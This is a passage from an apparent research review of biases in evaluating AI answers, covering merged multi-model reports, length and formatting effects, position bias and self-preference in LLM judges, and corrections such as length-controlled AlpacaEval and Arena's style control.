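GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 64.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.7. The Council's half-point lead over Claude is well within the margin of error, as is its deficit of about 0.1 points in presentation. Carefully combining three answers therefore produced a report about as good, and about as well presented, as the best of the three models produced alone. The Council's lead over direct fusion is also doubtful, because it reversed on the 68 questions where both methods used a version of Grok with the same label.

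The Council report left out about half of what only one model contributed. It met 99.1% of the rubric requirements that all three original answers met, but 51.1% of those that only one answer met. Direct fusion met 43.7% of the requirements that only one answer met.

Pasting the three answers together would have kept all of their content. But 61% of the requirements met by any of the answers were met by all three, so a pasted report would have made most of its points three times. Nobody in these studies asked raters to choose between a merged report and a pasted one with the same content. Wu and colleagues scored each report separately, and Khairi and colleagues compared merged answers with a single answer from one model, which is already integrated.

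### Coherence in the rating guidelines

Some raters favour integrated answers because their instructions require it. NVIDIA's annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* rated each answer on a five-point scale for coherence and clarity before they ranked the pair. In condensed form, the scale runs as follows:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | Clear and self-consistent throughout, with a logical flow |
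| 4 | One or two confusing places, or a small amount of repetition or irrelevant content |
| 3 | Some contradictions, blatant repetition or sections that are hard to follow |
| 2 | Mostly hard to follow, with constant repetition or mostly irrelevant content |
| 1 | Incomprehensible or completely irrelevant |

Annotators could also tick boxes for repetitions, contradictions and style changes. NVIDIA asked them to look for inconsistencies within the answer and for "unwarranted style changes" from earlier turns of the conversation.

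In the final ranking, correctness took priority over coherence, and coherence over length. If two answers were both correct and followed the instructions but one was significantly clearer, annotators were to rate the clearer one "better", the middle of three grades of preference. An annotator who follows these rules will choose an integrated answer over a fragmented one with the same facts. We can infer little from that vote about what the annotator would have preferred without instructions, but a reward model trained on such votes may well learn the same preference.

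About half of the annotators' written justifications (49.5%) contain a word that NVIDIA associates with coherence, nearly the same share as for correctness. The list of words includes "repetitive" and "redundant", but also "relevant", "direct" and "formatted", so this doesn't mean that half the votes depended on how well the parts of an answer fit together.

The coherence score combines faults that differ greatly in seriousness. Two contradictory doses in a medical answer could harm someone, while a paragraph that turns chatty is at worst a distraction. Either could lower the score by a point or two. To learn how much raters mind a change of voice, we would need the tick boxes as well as the score.

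### When a conversation changes models

Voice can also change between turns of a conversation. In March 2026, Arena began converting 10% of its direct chats, where a user talks to a single model, into battles, where two randomly chosen models answer the user's next message. When Arena started counting these votes in May, it reported that a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena did not report the size or cause of this advantage.

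Arena hides model names until after the vote, so voters can't simply have been choosing a familiar one. One possible explanation is continuity of voice. Models from one developer tend to have a similar tone and layout, so a related model's answer may read like a continuation of the conversation. Another is that users already liked the model they had chosen. Someone who picks Claude for its manner would probably prefer another Claude model's answers in a fresh conversation too. Related models may also make similar assumptions about the task, so the new answer may fit the earlier ones in content, whatever its tone.

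Arena could separate the first two explanations by showing the same conversations and both candidate answers to people who had not chosen the original model. If they also favoured the relative, the users' own tastes couldn't be the whole explanation, but if the advantage disappeared, continuity would be a poor explanation. Removing the earlier turns would also help, if the last message makes sense without them.

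Arena treats the advantage as a bias and corrects for it when calculating the ranking. NVIDIA's annotators are supposed to penalise an unwarranted change of style between turns. Both policies make sense, because a leaderboard shouldn't credit a model just because a related model answered first, and a user halfway through drafting a speech may have good reason to want the rest in the same voice.

### Separating integration from length

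None of these studies changes only the voice of an answer while keeping its facts and length the same, so we can't tell from them whether a unified voice wins any votes, let alone how many. An evaluator could start by separating the effect of integration as a whole from the effect of length.

Suppose the evaluator writes four versions of each answer, all with the same facts. Two are short and two are long, and one of each length is integrated while the other is fragmented. Raters compare every version with the same reference answer. These are the invented win rates:

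| | Short | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 62% | 58% | 60% |
| Fragmented | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Average | 56% | 49% | |

Integration adds 12 points to the short version and 18 to the long one, an average of 15. Extra length takes 4 points off an integrated answer and 10 off a fragmented one, an average of 7.

If the evaluator had tested only the short integrated version and the long fragmented one, the gap would have been 22 points, and the data would not have shown how much of it came from length and how much from integration. Real systems could easily produce this pairing, because pasted answers tend to repeat themselves and so grow longer.

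Even with all four results, the gap can be divided in more than one way. If the evaluator starts with the long fragmented version and integrates it before shortening it, integration accounts for 18 points and brevity for 4. If the evaluator shortens it first, brevity accounts for 10 and integration for 12. The averages, 15 for integration and 7 for brevity, lie halfway between these results. The order matters because, in this example, length harms a fragmented answer more than an integrated one. Real raters may plausibly react this way, since a longer patchwork has more joins to interrupt their reading, but this would need testing.

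With 400 independent votes per version and no ties, each of the two average effects would have a 95% interval of about ±5 points, so both would differ reliably from zero. The effect of integration differs by 6 points between long and short answers, but the uncertainty on that difference would be almost ±10 points. The evaluator would need more than 1,000 votes per version to distinguish that difference from zero.

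The facts are the hardest thing to keep the same across versions, because writers who connect two pieces often add a claim. "The firm cut its prices. Sales rose." contains two facts, while "Sales rose because the firm cut its prices" adds a third, that the price cut caused the rise. An evaluator should have someone check the versions against a list of facts and either remove the new claims or add them to every version. The test also has to exclude contradictions, because two versions can't contain the same facts if one of them contradicts itself.

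This would still not isolate voice, because the fragmented versions would also lack transitions and a conclusion. To isolate it, the evaluator could write one answer entirely in a formal voice and again entirely in a casual one, with the same facts, order, headings and length. Two mixed versions would alternate between the voices from paragraph to paragraph, one starting formally and the other casually. If the formal version wins 55% of comparisons against the reference, the casual one 51%, and the mixed ones 47% on average, then the shifts in voice lower the win rate by about 6 percentage points from the uniform versions' average of 53%. The evaluator needs both uniform versions because, with only the formal one, a dislike of casual writing could look like a dislike of changes in voice.

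### When pieces serve the reader better

Readers don't always need an integrated answer. Someone looking up one error code in a list doesn't need transitions between the entries or a conclusion. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) makes a related distinction for a biomedical question-answering competition. When a question calls for a list, pooling items from several models' answers finds more of the correct ones but risks including more wrong ones. For prose summaries, selecting a single model's answer is better if the system can't write a new one. This difference is largely due to the competition's scoring, because the list score counts matching items and doesn't measure how well they read together.

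Writing in independent parts can also suit larger tasks. Ning and colleagues found that writing a short program in pieces failed because each line depended on names defined in the others. They expected the approach to work better for big programs, where the outline can specify how the modules connect before anyone writes them. A report with self-contained chapters for different departments might work similarly if its writers agree on definitions first.

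The case for keeping pieces separate is strongest when sources disagree. If one guideline recommends screening from age 40 and another from age 50, an answer that recommends "about 45" reads smoothly but matches neither. A reader needs both numbers, who recommends each, and preferably why they differ. An integrated answer can include all of this if its writer preserves the disagreement. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the notes for a question about New Zealand's steel market included the instruction "Do not combine into a false average without stating methods." The final report used one model's employment figures, with a warning that they were not official statistics. It scored 88.1, while the three original answers scored 81.7, 67.6 and 58.9. Pasting the answers together would have kept the figures but could have left the warning pages away from them.

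The same method did worse on a question about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans. Two of the original answers got full marks for addressing whether the budget was sufficient, but the combined report expressed so much uncertainty that it got one mark out of four. It also did not rank the insurers firmly. It scored 57.4 overall, lower than any of the three originals. Some of this caution may have been justified, since the models couldn't look anything up. Still, a reader might have learned more from the three recommendations side by side, with their reasons, than from one report that reduced them to general advice.

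Separate pieces also make it easier to see which source supports which claim. In *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on research questions and scored the reports' readability separately from how well the evidence supported them. Most of the models wrote fluent, well-structured reports. But depending on the model, only 3.8% to 11.5% of its reports passed the last check, which required the cited evidence to support every claim the answer depended on. A rater who sees only a smooth report has little reason to suspect this, but a list of claims with a source beside each would at least show where a source is missing.

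## Controls applied before and during the vote

Evaluators who don't want length or polish to decide a vote can edit the answers before raters see them or change how raters compare them. Editing can make an answer less useful, because the features that sway raters can also help readers.

### Enforcing a length budget

The simplest control is to ask every model for the same number of words, but models often miss the target. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites research in which models wrote too much despite being told to be concise. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues mostly got drafts that were too short. They asked four models to summarise 200 Guardian science articles, published between July and October 2025, at 10% of each article's length, and accepted anything within a tenth of that target. GPT-OSS-120b landed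 in this range with 60% of its first drafts, Qwen3-235B with half and Kimi-K2 with a fifth. GLM-4.5-Air did so with only 7%, and its median draft was less than a quarter of the target length.

The researchers then put every summary through a loop called Divide-Verify-Refine. A program counts the words in a draft. If the count is outside the range, the program sends the model the count, the target and the difference, along with a request for a revision. For an 800-word article, the target is 80 words and the range is 72 to 88. If a draft has 60 words, the program sends feedback that the model can add 20 words of important detail. If a draft has 100 words, the feedback is that the draft is 20 words over and the model should shorten it but keep the most important information.

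The model gets five attempts in one conversation. If they all fail, the program starts a new conversation and prompts for 80% of the target, then 60% in later restarts, but it still checks each draft against the real target. If 100 attempts fail, it keeps the closest draft, which happened with only 4 of the 800 summaries. GPT-OSS-120b needed 1.4 attempts on average and GLM needed 5.1.

Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) compared every pair of summaries in both orders, giving 2,400 verdicts each. The loop cut the longer summary's share of wins from 74% to 57%, and the average length gap between winning and losing summaries shrank to about one word.

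Length bias may not explain the whole 17-point drop. Many of GLM's first drafts were so short that they must have left out facts the revised versions could include, so the loop evened out information as well as length. The remaining 57% is also hard to interpret. Few judges would notice one extra word, but a summary that uses its full allowance may fit in one more detail.

Like the matched-length comparison by Hu and colleagues, a length budget does not reward brevity. It can also lead a model to pad an answer that is already complete, and revising to meet the budget may remove or distort facts. Zarei and colleagues checked only the word counts, although they found almost no relationship between the number of revisions and the judges' preferences. Budgets suit summaries, where a fixed length is often part of the task, but are less suitable for open questions, where deciding how much to say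 is part of answering well.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests the easier option of cutting answers to a fixed length before judging. Cutting can remove the conclusion or the last step of a procedure. Judges in Soumik's experiment nearly always preferred complete answers to truncated ones, so this method could penalise any answer that makes its main point last.

### Removing the formatting

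An evaluator can remove formatting from answers or ask models to write without it. Asking is riskier because it can change what the models say. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave models 40 questions with small restrictions, such as a ban on bullets, commas or the word "the". For a sample of the questions, GPT-4o listed the facts in each unrestricted answer and checked which ones also appeared in the restricted answer. With bullets, numbered lists and dashes banned, three models' answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the facts.

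Some of this loss may be ordinary variation, since a second unrestricted answer would probably also omit some facts from the first. But ten human raters, who didn't know which answers were restricted, also rated the restricted ones less comprehensive, by 17% to 47% depending on the model, averaged over all the restrictions.

The models did better when they wrote freely and then rewrote the answer. With bans on commas and "the", rewriting kept 59% to 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when the model followed the ban from the start. These models were small (7 or 8 billion parameters), and newer ones may do better. Even so, it seems safer to remove formatting after the answer is complete.

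Deleting formatting symbols such as asterisks and hash signs from both answers before the vote makes them look equally plain without changing their words. But the steps of a recipe may then run together, or a table may become a string of numbers. The resulting vote is useful for comparing what the two answers say, but not how easy they are to follow.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

A language model can even out tone, vocabulary and layout at once by rewriting both answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Beyond the Surface* whether this reduces self-preference. They measured how much higher a model's win rate was when it judged its own answers than when a panel of other models judged them. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B in the same "attractive" style, this gap fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the 8B model and from 3.3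 to 1.4 for the 70B model. Familiar style seems to explain much, but not all, of the self-preference in this pair.

The choice of rewriter matters. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025), judges compared answers to reading-comprehension questions with known correct options. Judges were less likely to choose their own wrong answers after two words in them were replaced with synonyms. Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With no difference in style, the judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with, and rewriting can't correct that when the answer is wrong.

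Zhou and colleagues used a stricter control for questions with short answers. They had a model write two responses that were identical except for the answer, both in the style of an existing response. This tests only whether the judge can recognise the correct answer, but it discards each model's own explanation.

Rewriting can also repair the faults the evaluator wants to measure. It may correct an answer's grammar, add missing transitions and remove repetition, so the rater sees a unified answer instead of the original fragmented one. It can spoil a good answer too. For example, humor, one of the styles Chen, Wang and colleagues tried, would ruin an apology to a customer. The evaluator should check that both rewrites still make the original claims, and shouldn't use votes on them to decide which model writes better.

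### Swapping the order

Once the summaries in the Guardian experiment were the same length, the judges' verdicts often depended on which summary came first. The standard way to detect this is an order swap. The judge compares the same two answers twice, once with each answer in first place. For the imaginary models Ash and Birch, the possible outcomes include these:

| Outcome | Verdict with Ash first | Verdict with Birch first | Interpretation |
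|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner twice | Ash | Ash | The preference survives the swap |
| Same slot twice | Ash | Birch | The judge chose whichever answer came first |
| Tie once | Ash | Tie | The judge wavered between a preference and a tie |
| Tie twice | Tie | Tie | The judge saw no clear difference either time |

The usual rule, as in Soumik's combined strategy, is to record a tie unless the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This records a tie both when the judge chooses by position and when it finds the answers equal, so evaluators should publish how often each outcome occurs. The rule can also discard correct verdicts when one answer is clearly better, as happened with Soumik's judges on LLMBar. Mahbub and Feng dropped pairs with conflicting verdicts, which probably leaves the easier comparisons. Chen, Wang and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over the two orders.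 If a judge gives Ash a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, so the result is a lean towards Ash instead of a tie.

Showing each pair once in random order takes half as many judgments as showing it in both orders. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content on 30% of pairs, and prefers Ash on 70% of the rest. Ash wins 79% of the time if it always comes first, and 64% in random order. Randomising stops position from favouring either model, but the 64% win rate still understates Ash's true 70%.

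When Zarei and colleagues required a winner, their judges chose the same slot twice on 24% to 53% of pairs. The favoured slot depended on the prompt's layout. With the article placed before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot twice on 52% of pairs and the second twice on only 1%. With the article placed after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a position bias measured with one prompt applies to another.

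Other judges have also shown large position effects. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in both orders. It chose the second position both times in 794 cases and the first position both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, with 68 and 38 cases. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 55.6% of pairs in one set of long outputs. People may be less susceptible. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken conversations, human raters showed little preference for either position.

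### Why a position score near zero can hide frequent flips

Soumik's judges had position scores of at most 0.04, but they compared identical answers, the easiest kind of tie. Two good summaries with different facts are harder to compare, and a judge may choose by position when neither is clearly better, which could explain flip rates of up to 53%.

A position score can also be near zero because opposite errors cancel. If a judge chooses the first slot in both orders on 15 of 100 pairs and the second slot in both orders on another 15, its score is zero, but 30 of its verdicts have flipped. Mikhailov and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B had a score of −0.01 but kept its verdict on only 68% of pairs. It chose the first slot in both orders on 4.9% and the second slot in both orders on 5.7%. On the remaining 21% or so, it called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

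Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the order stays the same. Zarei and colleagues sent their judges identical prompts three times for 50 of the articles, and GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts between runs. When the answers were swapped, it chose the same slot both times on 21% to 26% of pairs, so much of that could be random. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed only 4.1% of its verdicts between identical runs but chose the same slot after a swap on 31% to 33% of pairs, so order was probably the main cause. It's worth running the same order twice before attributing a flip to position.

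The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most of a judge's inconsistency are therefore often the least important for recovering a ranking. If so, the inconsistency is less of a concern for separating strong models from weak ones than for ranking models at the top of a leaderboard, where most pairs are close.

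Text similarity doesn't predict which pairs will flip. In the Guardian experiment, the pairs that flipped had an average similarity of 0.876 and those that didn't had 0.868, where 1 is the closest possible match. Nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, and two summaries can be similar in wording but differ in quality.

### An Equal option and a written analysis

Zarei and colleagues tested two remedies for position bias. The first let the judge answer "Equal" instead of picking a winner. The second was a reflection step, in which the judge analysed each summary separately for factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, without naming a winner. The judge then used both analyses to compare the summaries on each criterion. The analyses stayed the same when the order of the summaries changed.

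The table shows how often swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict, counting both "same slot twice" and "tie once". Every column of figures except the first comes from judging by criterion.

| Judge and position of the article | Overall preference, winner required | Neither remedy | Equal only | Reflection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 28.0% | 73.8% | 44.7% | 61.6% | 36.0% |
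| GPT-4o-mini, after | 45.9% | 82.2% | 61.1% | 63.2% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, before | 27.1% | 40.3% | 32.1% | 26.7% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, after | 48.6% | 49.9% | 52.8% | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, before | 25.2% | 32.8% | 19.1% | 40.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, after | 23.7% | 34.1% | 21.8% | 39.2% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, before | 53.2% | 40.3% | 35.6% | 45.1% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, after | 32.7% | 37.5% | 48.0% | 30.9% | 13.0% |

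Using both remedies cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with using neither. But judging by criterion had itself raised disagreement in seven of the eight settings. Compared with asking only for an overall winner, the full procedure's effect on disagreement ranged from a 66% reduction for DeepSeek-V3.1 to a 29% increase for GPT-4o-mini, both with the article first. This comparison is rough because one procedure uses a single question and the other uses four.

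Adding the Equal option to the overall question, without criteria or reflection, raised disagreement in six of the eight settings. Judges often called a tie in one order and chose a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The change in the prompt's wording alone seems to have made it choose the first slot more often.

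Much of the consistency from the full procedure came from ties. Judges called a tie on 51% to 67% of comparisons in both orders and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. A judge that always answered "Equal" would be perfectly consistent but would not help evaluators choose between answers. Disagreement remained high on informativeness, with a median of 43% across the eight settings, compared with 4% on fluency.

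The experiment measures only whether each judge is consistent, and a judge could consistently choose the worse summary. Zarei and colleagues collected no human votes, so we don't know whether the more consistent verdicts are closer to what people prefer.

### Telling the judge what to ignore

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest control to apply, but it does little about length. The instruction Hou and colleagues tried barely changed their judges' verdicts. Asking the same judges to reason step by step changed 5% to 16% of their verdicts, though the researchers didn't test whether the new verdicts were better.

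Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, compared a warning about a specific bias with a second pass, in which the judge examined its own verdict for that bias and then decided again. Each cell gives the judge's accuracy with a standard prompt, with the warning, and with the second pass:

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Fake citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0%, 95.2%, 98.6% | 97.6%, 96.8%, 98.4% | 78.8%, 90.6%, 84.4% |
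| GPT-OSS-120b | 95.0%, 94.4%, 95.8% | 95.2%, 94.6%, 97.2% | 71.2%, 82.8%, 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4%, 75.4%, 91.6% | 91.2%, 90.8%, 95.6% | 51.0%, 74.8%, 65.6% |

The warning helped greatly with fake citations but slightly lowered accuracy on formatting for every judge, and on length for two of the three. Perhaps a judge can set aside a citation more easily than length, which is harder to separate from what the answer says. The second pass worked better for length and formatting. It did less for fake citations because the judge often identified a citation as false but still called its own verdict unbiased.

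In the formatting and citation tests, the wrong answer was always the one with the formatting or citations. A judge that rejected every such answer would get a perfect score, so the tests can't show whether a correction goes too far. Telling judges to penalise unnecessary length, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises, could also overcorrect. Before relying on such an instruction, an evaluator should try it on padded and truncated pairs like Soumik's to check that the judge doesn't simply prefer short answers.

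### Reasons, panels and hidden names

Asking a judge to explain its choice before voting has mixed results. Mikhailov and colleagues scored judges on how well they predicted human choices of A, B or a tie, with equal weight for each outcome. Explanations raised the average score by 1.4 points out of 100 when the judge assessed all the criteria in one call, but lowered it by 1.5 when it assessed each criterion in a separate call. The gain came largely from three weak judges that often failed to give a usable verdict, while six of the other nine scored lower.

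A convincing explanation isn't evidence of a correct verdict. When a judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the explanation argued coherently for the wrong answer, and people who read only the explanation could identify the judge's choice 87% of the time.

Panels of judges help if their members make different mistakes. Three independent judges that are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Real judges seem closer to the second case. A majority vote of the best five judges for PRIMEAPE scored 48.9, slightly below the best single judge at 49.4, and a panel of all twelve scored 45.7. The five agreed with one another more than with people, and on 8.9% of comparisons all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. Using judges from different developers may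 not solve this, because judges from different families agreed about as often as judges from the same family.

Hiding the models' names stops raters from voting for a familiar brand, but the writing can still reveal which model produced an answer. Mahbub and Feng found that model judges could often identify their own unlabelled answers, and were more likely to favour a wrong answer when they recognised it as theirs. The label alone may matter little to a model. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review a verdict, its accuracy changed by at most 0.8 percentage points depending on whether they described the verdict as its own or another model's.

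### Training and checking human raters

Human raters need controls too. For PRIMEAPE, 15 annotators each completed five training examples, and a lead annotator checked their understanding before they could start. The annotators looked up facts when necessary and wrote a reason for every choice. The lead or another annotator then reviewed the work. Each pair took 12 minutes on average, which comes to about $5 at the average pay of $25 an hour, before the cost of review.

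This training didn't produce a common standard across languages. Annotators called a tie on naturalness for 95.1% of French pairs but only 2.5% of Hindi ones. The answers differed between languages, but a gap this large suggests that the few annotators in each language also understood "more human-like" differently. When annotators chose a winner, they picked answer A 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety. That could be position bias, or the better answers may have appeared as A more often. Swapping the order for a second group of annotators would show which explanation is right.

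Attention checks catch raters who aren't reading. An evaluator can include a pair in which one answer addresses a different question, or repeat an earlier pair in the opposite order. The repeated pair would have caught Soumik's third annotator, who always clicked "Response 1". These checks don't remove shared preferences for style, because a careful rater who likes bold text will pass both. Evaluators also shouldn't exclude raters just for disagreeing with the majority, because some may have noticed an error the others missed.

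## Statistical corrections applied after the vote

Evaluators can also correct the ranking after the vote, without changing the answers or the votes. They fit a regression that estimates how much length or formatting contributed to the votes, then calculate what the result would have been if the two answers had matched on those features. Stiennon and colleagues made this kind of adjustment for summaries in 2020. This method avoids the damage that cutting or rewriting can do to an answer, and it works on votes collected years ago. The main risk is that the correction can penalize a model for useful content, since answers are often longer because they contain more of it.

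### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

In AlpacaEval, the 805-instruction test that Hu and colleagues used, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and also serves as the judge. For each pair, it gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The developers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people in their data had a similar preference for longer answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could raise their win rates a lot just by writing more.

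Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They modelled the judge's preference on each instruction as

P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic(θ + φ tanh(*d*/*s*) + ψγ)

where logistic is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula. The terms inside the brackets stand for the model, the length difference and the instruction:

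- θ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- *d* is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model.
- γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for this pair of models. This allows for a baseline that is good at coding, say, and poor at poetry.

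The tanh function limits the length effect. It is 0 when the lengths are equal, 0.76 when they differ by one standard deviation, 0.96 at two, and always below 1. An answer that is already much longer than its rival therefore gains very little from extra length.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set *d* to zero, which removes the length term, and average logistic(θ + ψγ) over all the instructions. Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 0.6, and the instruction is of average difficulty, with γ at zero. At the same length as the baseline's answer, the model's answer has a logistic(−0.4), or 40%, chance of winning. If it is one standard deviation longer, its chance rises to 51%, because −0.4 + 0.6 × 0.76 is about 0.06.

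The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and a score of 60% becomes 40% if the two models are swapped. Dividing the win rate by length would lose these properties.

The researchers first estimated the difficulty of every instruction using data from all the models. They then fitted θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores. This means the length effect has to be estimated from variation within a single model's answers. If a developer padded every answer by the same large amount, the tanh term would be close to 1 for all of them, and the regression couldn't separate it from θ. The padding would then probably still raise the model's score somewhat.

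### What the length control achieved in 2024

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates, in percent, before and after the correction:

| Model | Concise answers | Ordinary answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
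| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

Without the length correction, one sentence in the prompt raised Claude 2.1 from below Mixtral's ordinary score to well above it. With the correction, the prompt made much less difference, although most models still scored lower when they answered concisely. Even a perfect correction might not give a model's concise, ordinary and detailed answers equal scores, because a detailed answer may be more useful.

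Proprietary models with short answers gained the most from the correction. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Open models trained on preferences lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. The researchers knew of no automatic benchmark with a higher correlation. But the comparison covered 38 models, and the increase had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

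A later paper, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar gain from length control with the February 2024 Arena ranking, where the correlation rose from 0.927 to 0.975. With the August 2024 ranking, which covered more models, it rose only from 0.944 to 0.953. When the August ranking was itself adjusted for length, the correlation rose from 0.917 to 0.969. By then, length control was mostly improving agreement with other length-controlled rankings rather than with people's actual votes.

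Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own method. They took GPT-4's answers and cut almost all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened answers lost and the rest won, so a plain regression would attribute every loss to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Adding a mild penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

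"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compares its regression with two simpler corrections. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. The length-balanced win rate averages the win rate on instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and the win rate on those where it is shorter.

| | Raw | Length-controlled | Length-normalised | Length-balanced |
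|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Variation between concise, ordinary and detailed prompts | 26% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Points gained by truncating bad answers | 0.0 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 40.8 |

The length-balanced rate is very easy to manipulate because the few answers that are not truncated make up half the score. Length normalisation did surprisingly well for a crude method, and was harder to manipulate than the regression.

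These results all date from 2024 and come from fairly simple instructions in English. Researchers have since used the length-controlled win rate to compare training methods (Huang and colleagues) and AlpacaEval's answers to study judges (Roytburg and colleagues, 2026). The win rate is a poor guide to the best current models. Huang and colleagues had already trained a model with 9 billion parameters to a length-controlled win rate of 70% against GPT-4 Turbo, which leaves little room for stronger models to score higher, and the 0.98 may no longer hold.

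### How Arena's style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a similar correction for human votes. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when many users' experience suggested otherwise. It added four style features to the Bradley-Terry model: answer length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of models A and B, then

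P(A beats B) = logistic(*a* − *b* + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄)

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature. LMSYS calculated

*z* = normalise[(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)]

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A difference of 20 tokens gives a ratio of 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's formula would count both differences equally. The ratio is less suitable for formatting, because if one answer has no headers, the ratio is 1 whether the other has one header or ten.

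The evaluator estimates the strengths and the weights together, by the same maximum likelihood method as before. A model's style-controlled score is its strength from this larger regression. It predicts how the model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting. Arena uses one weight per feature for all models, prompts and voters, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model.

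Suppose Ash beats Birch two to one, and Ash's answers are typically 1.5 units longer on the normalised scale. Ash's lead is 0.69 in log-odds, or 120 points. With a length weight of 0.249, length accounts for about 0.37 of the log-odds lead. The remaining 0.32 equals 56 points and gives Ash a predicted win rate of 58% at equal length.

### What the 2024 coefficients mean

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

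| Feature | Weight with all four | Weight with formatting only | Weight with length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

These weights are in natural log-odds, so one unit of the length feature raises the win probability in an even contest from 50% to logistic(0.249), or 56%. Multiplying 0.249 by 173.7 converts it to 43 points on Arena's scale. One unit of the list feature corresponds to about 5 points, headers to 4 and bold text to 3.

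LMSYS's post doesn't define its "normalise" step, so we don't know how much longer an answer must be to count as one unit. If LMSYS divided by the standard deviation, as is usual, 43 points is the effect of one standard deviation of relative length. If that standard deviation were 0.2, for example, an answer twice as long as its rival would be 1.67 units longer and would win an otherwise even contest 60% of the time. If LMSYS used the raw ratio instead, the same answer would win only 52% of the time. The weights are therefore useful for comparing features with one another, but not for calculating the effect of doubling an answer's length.

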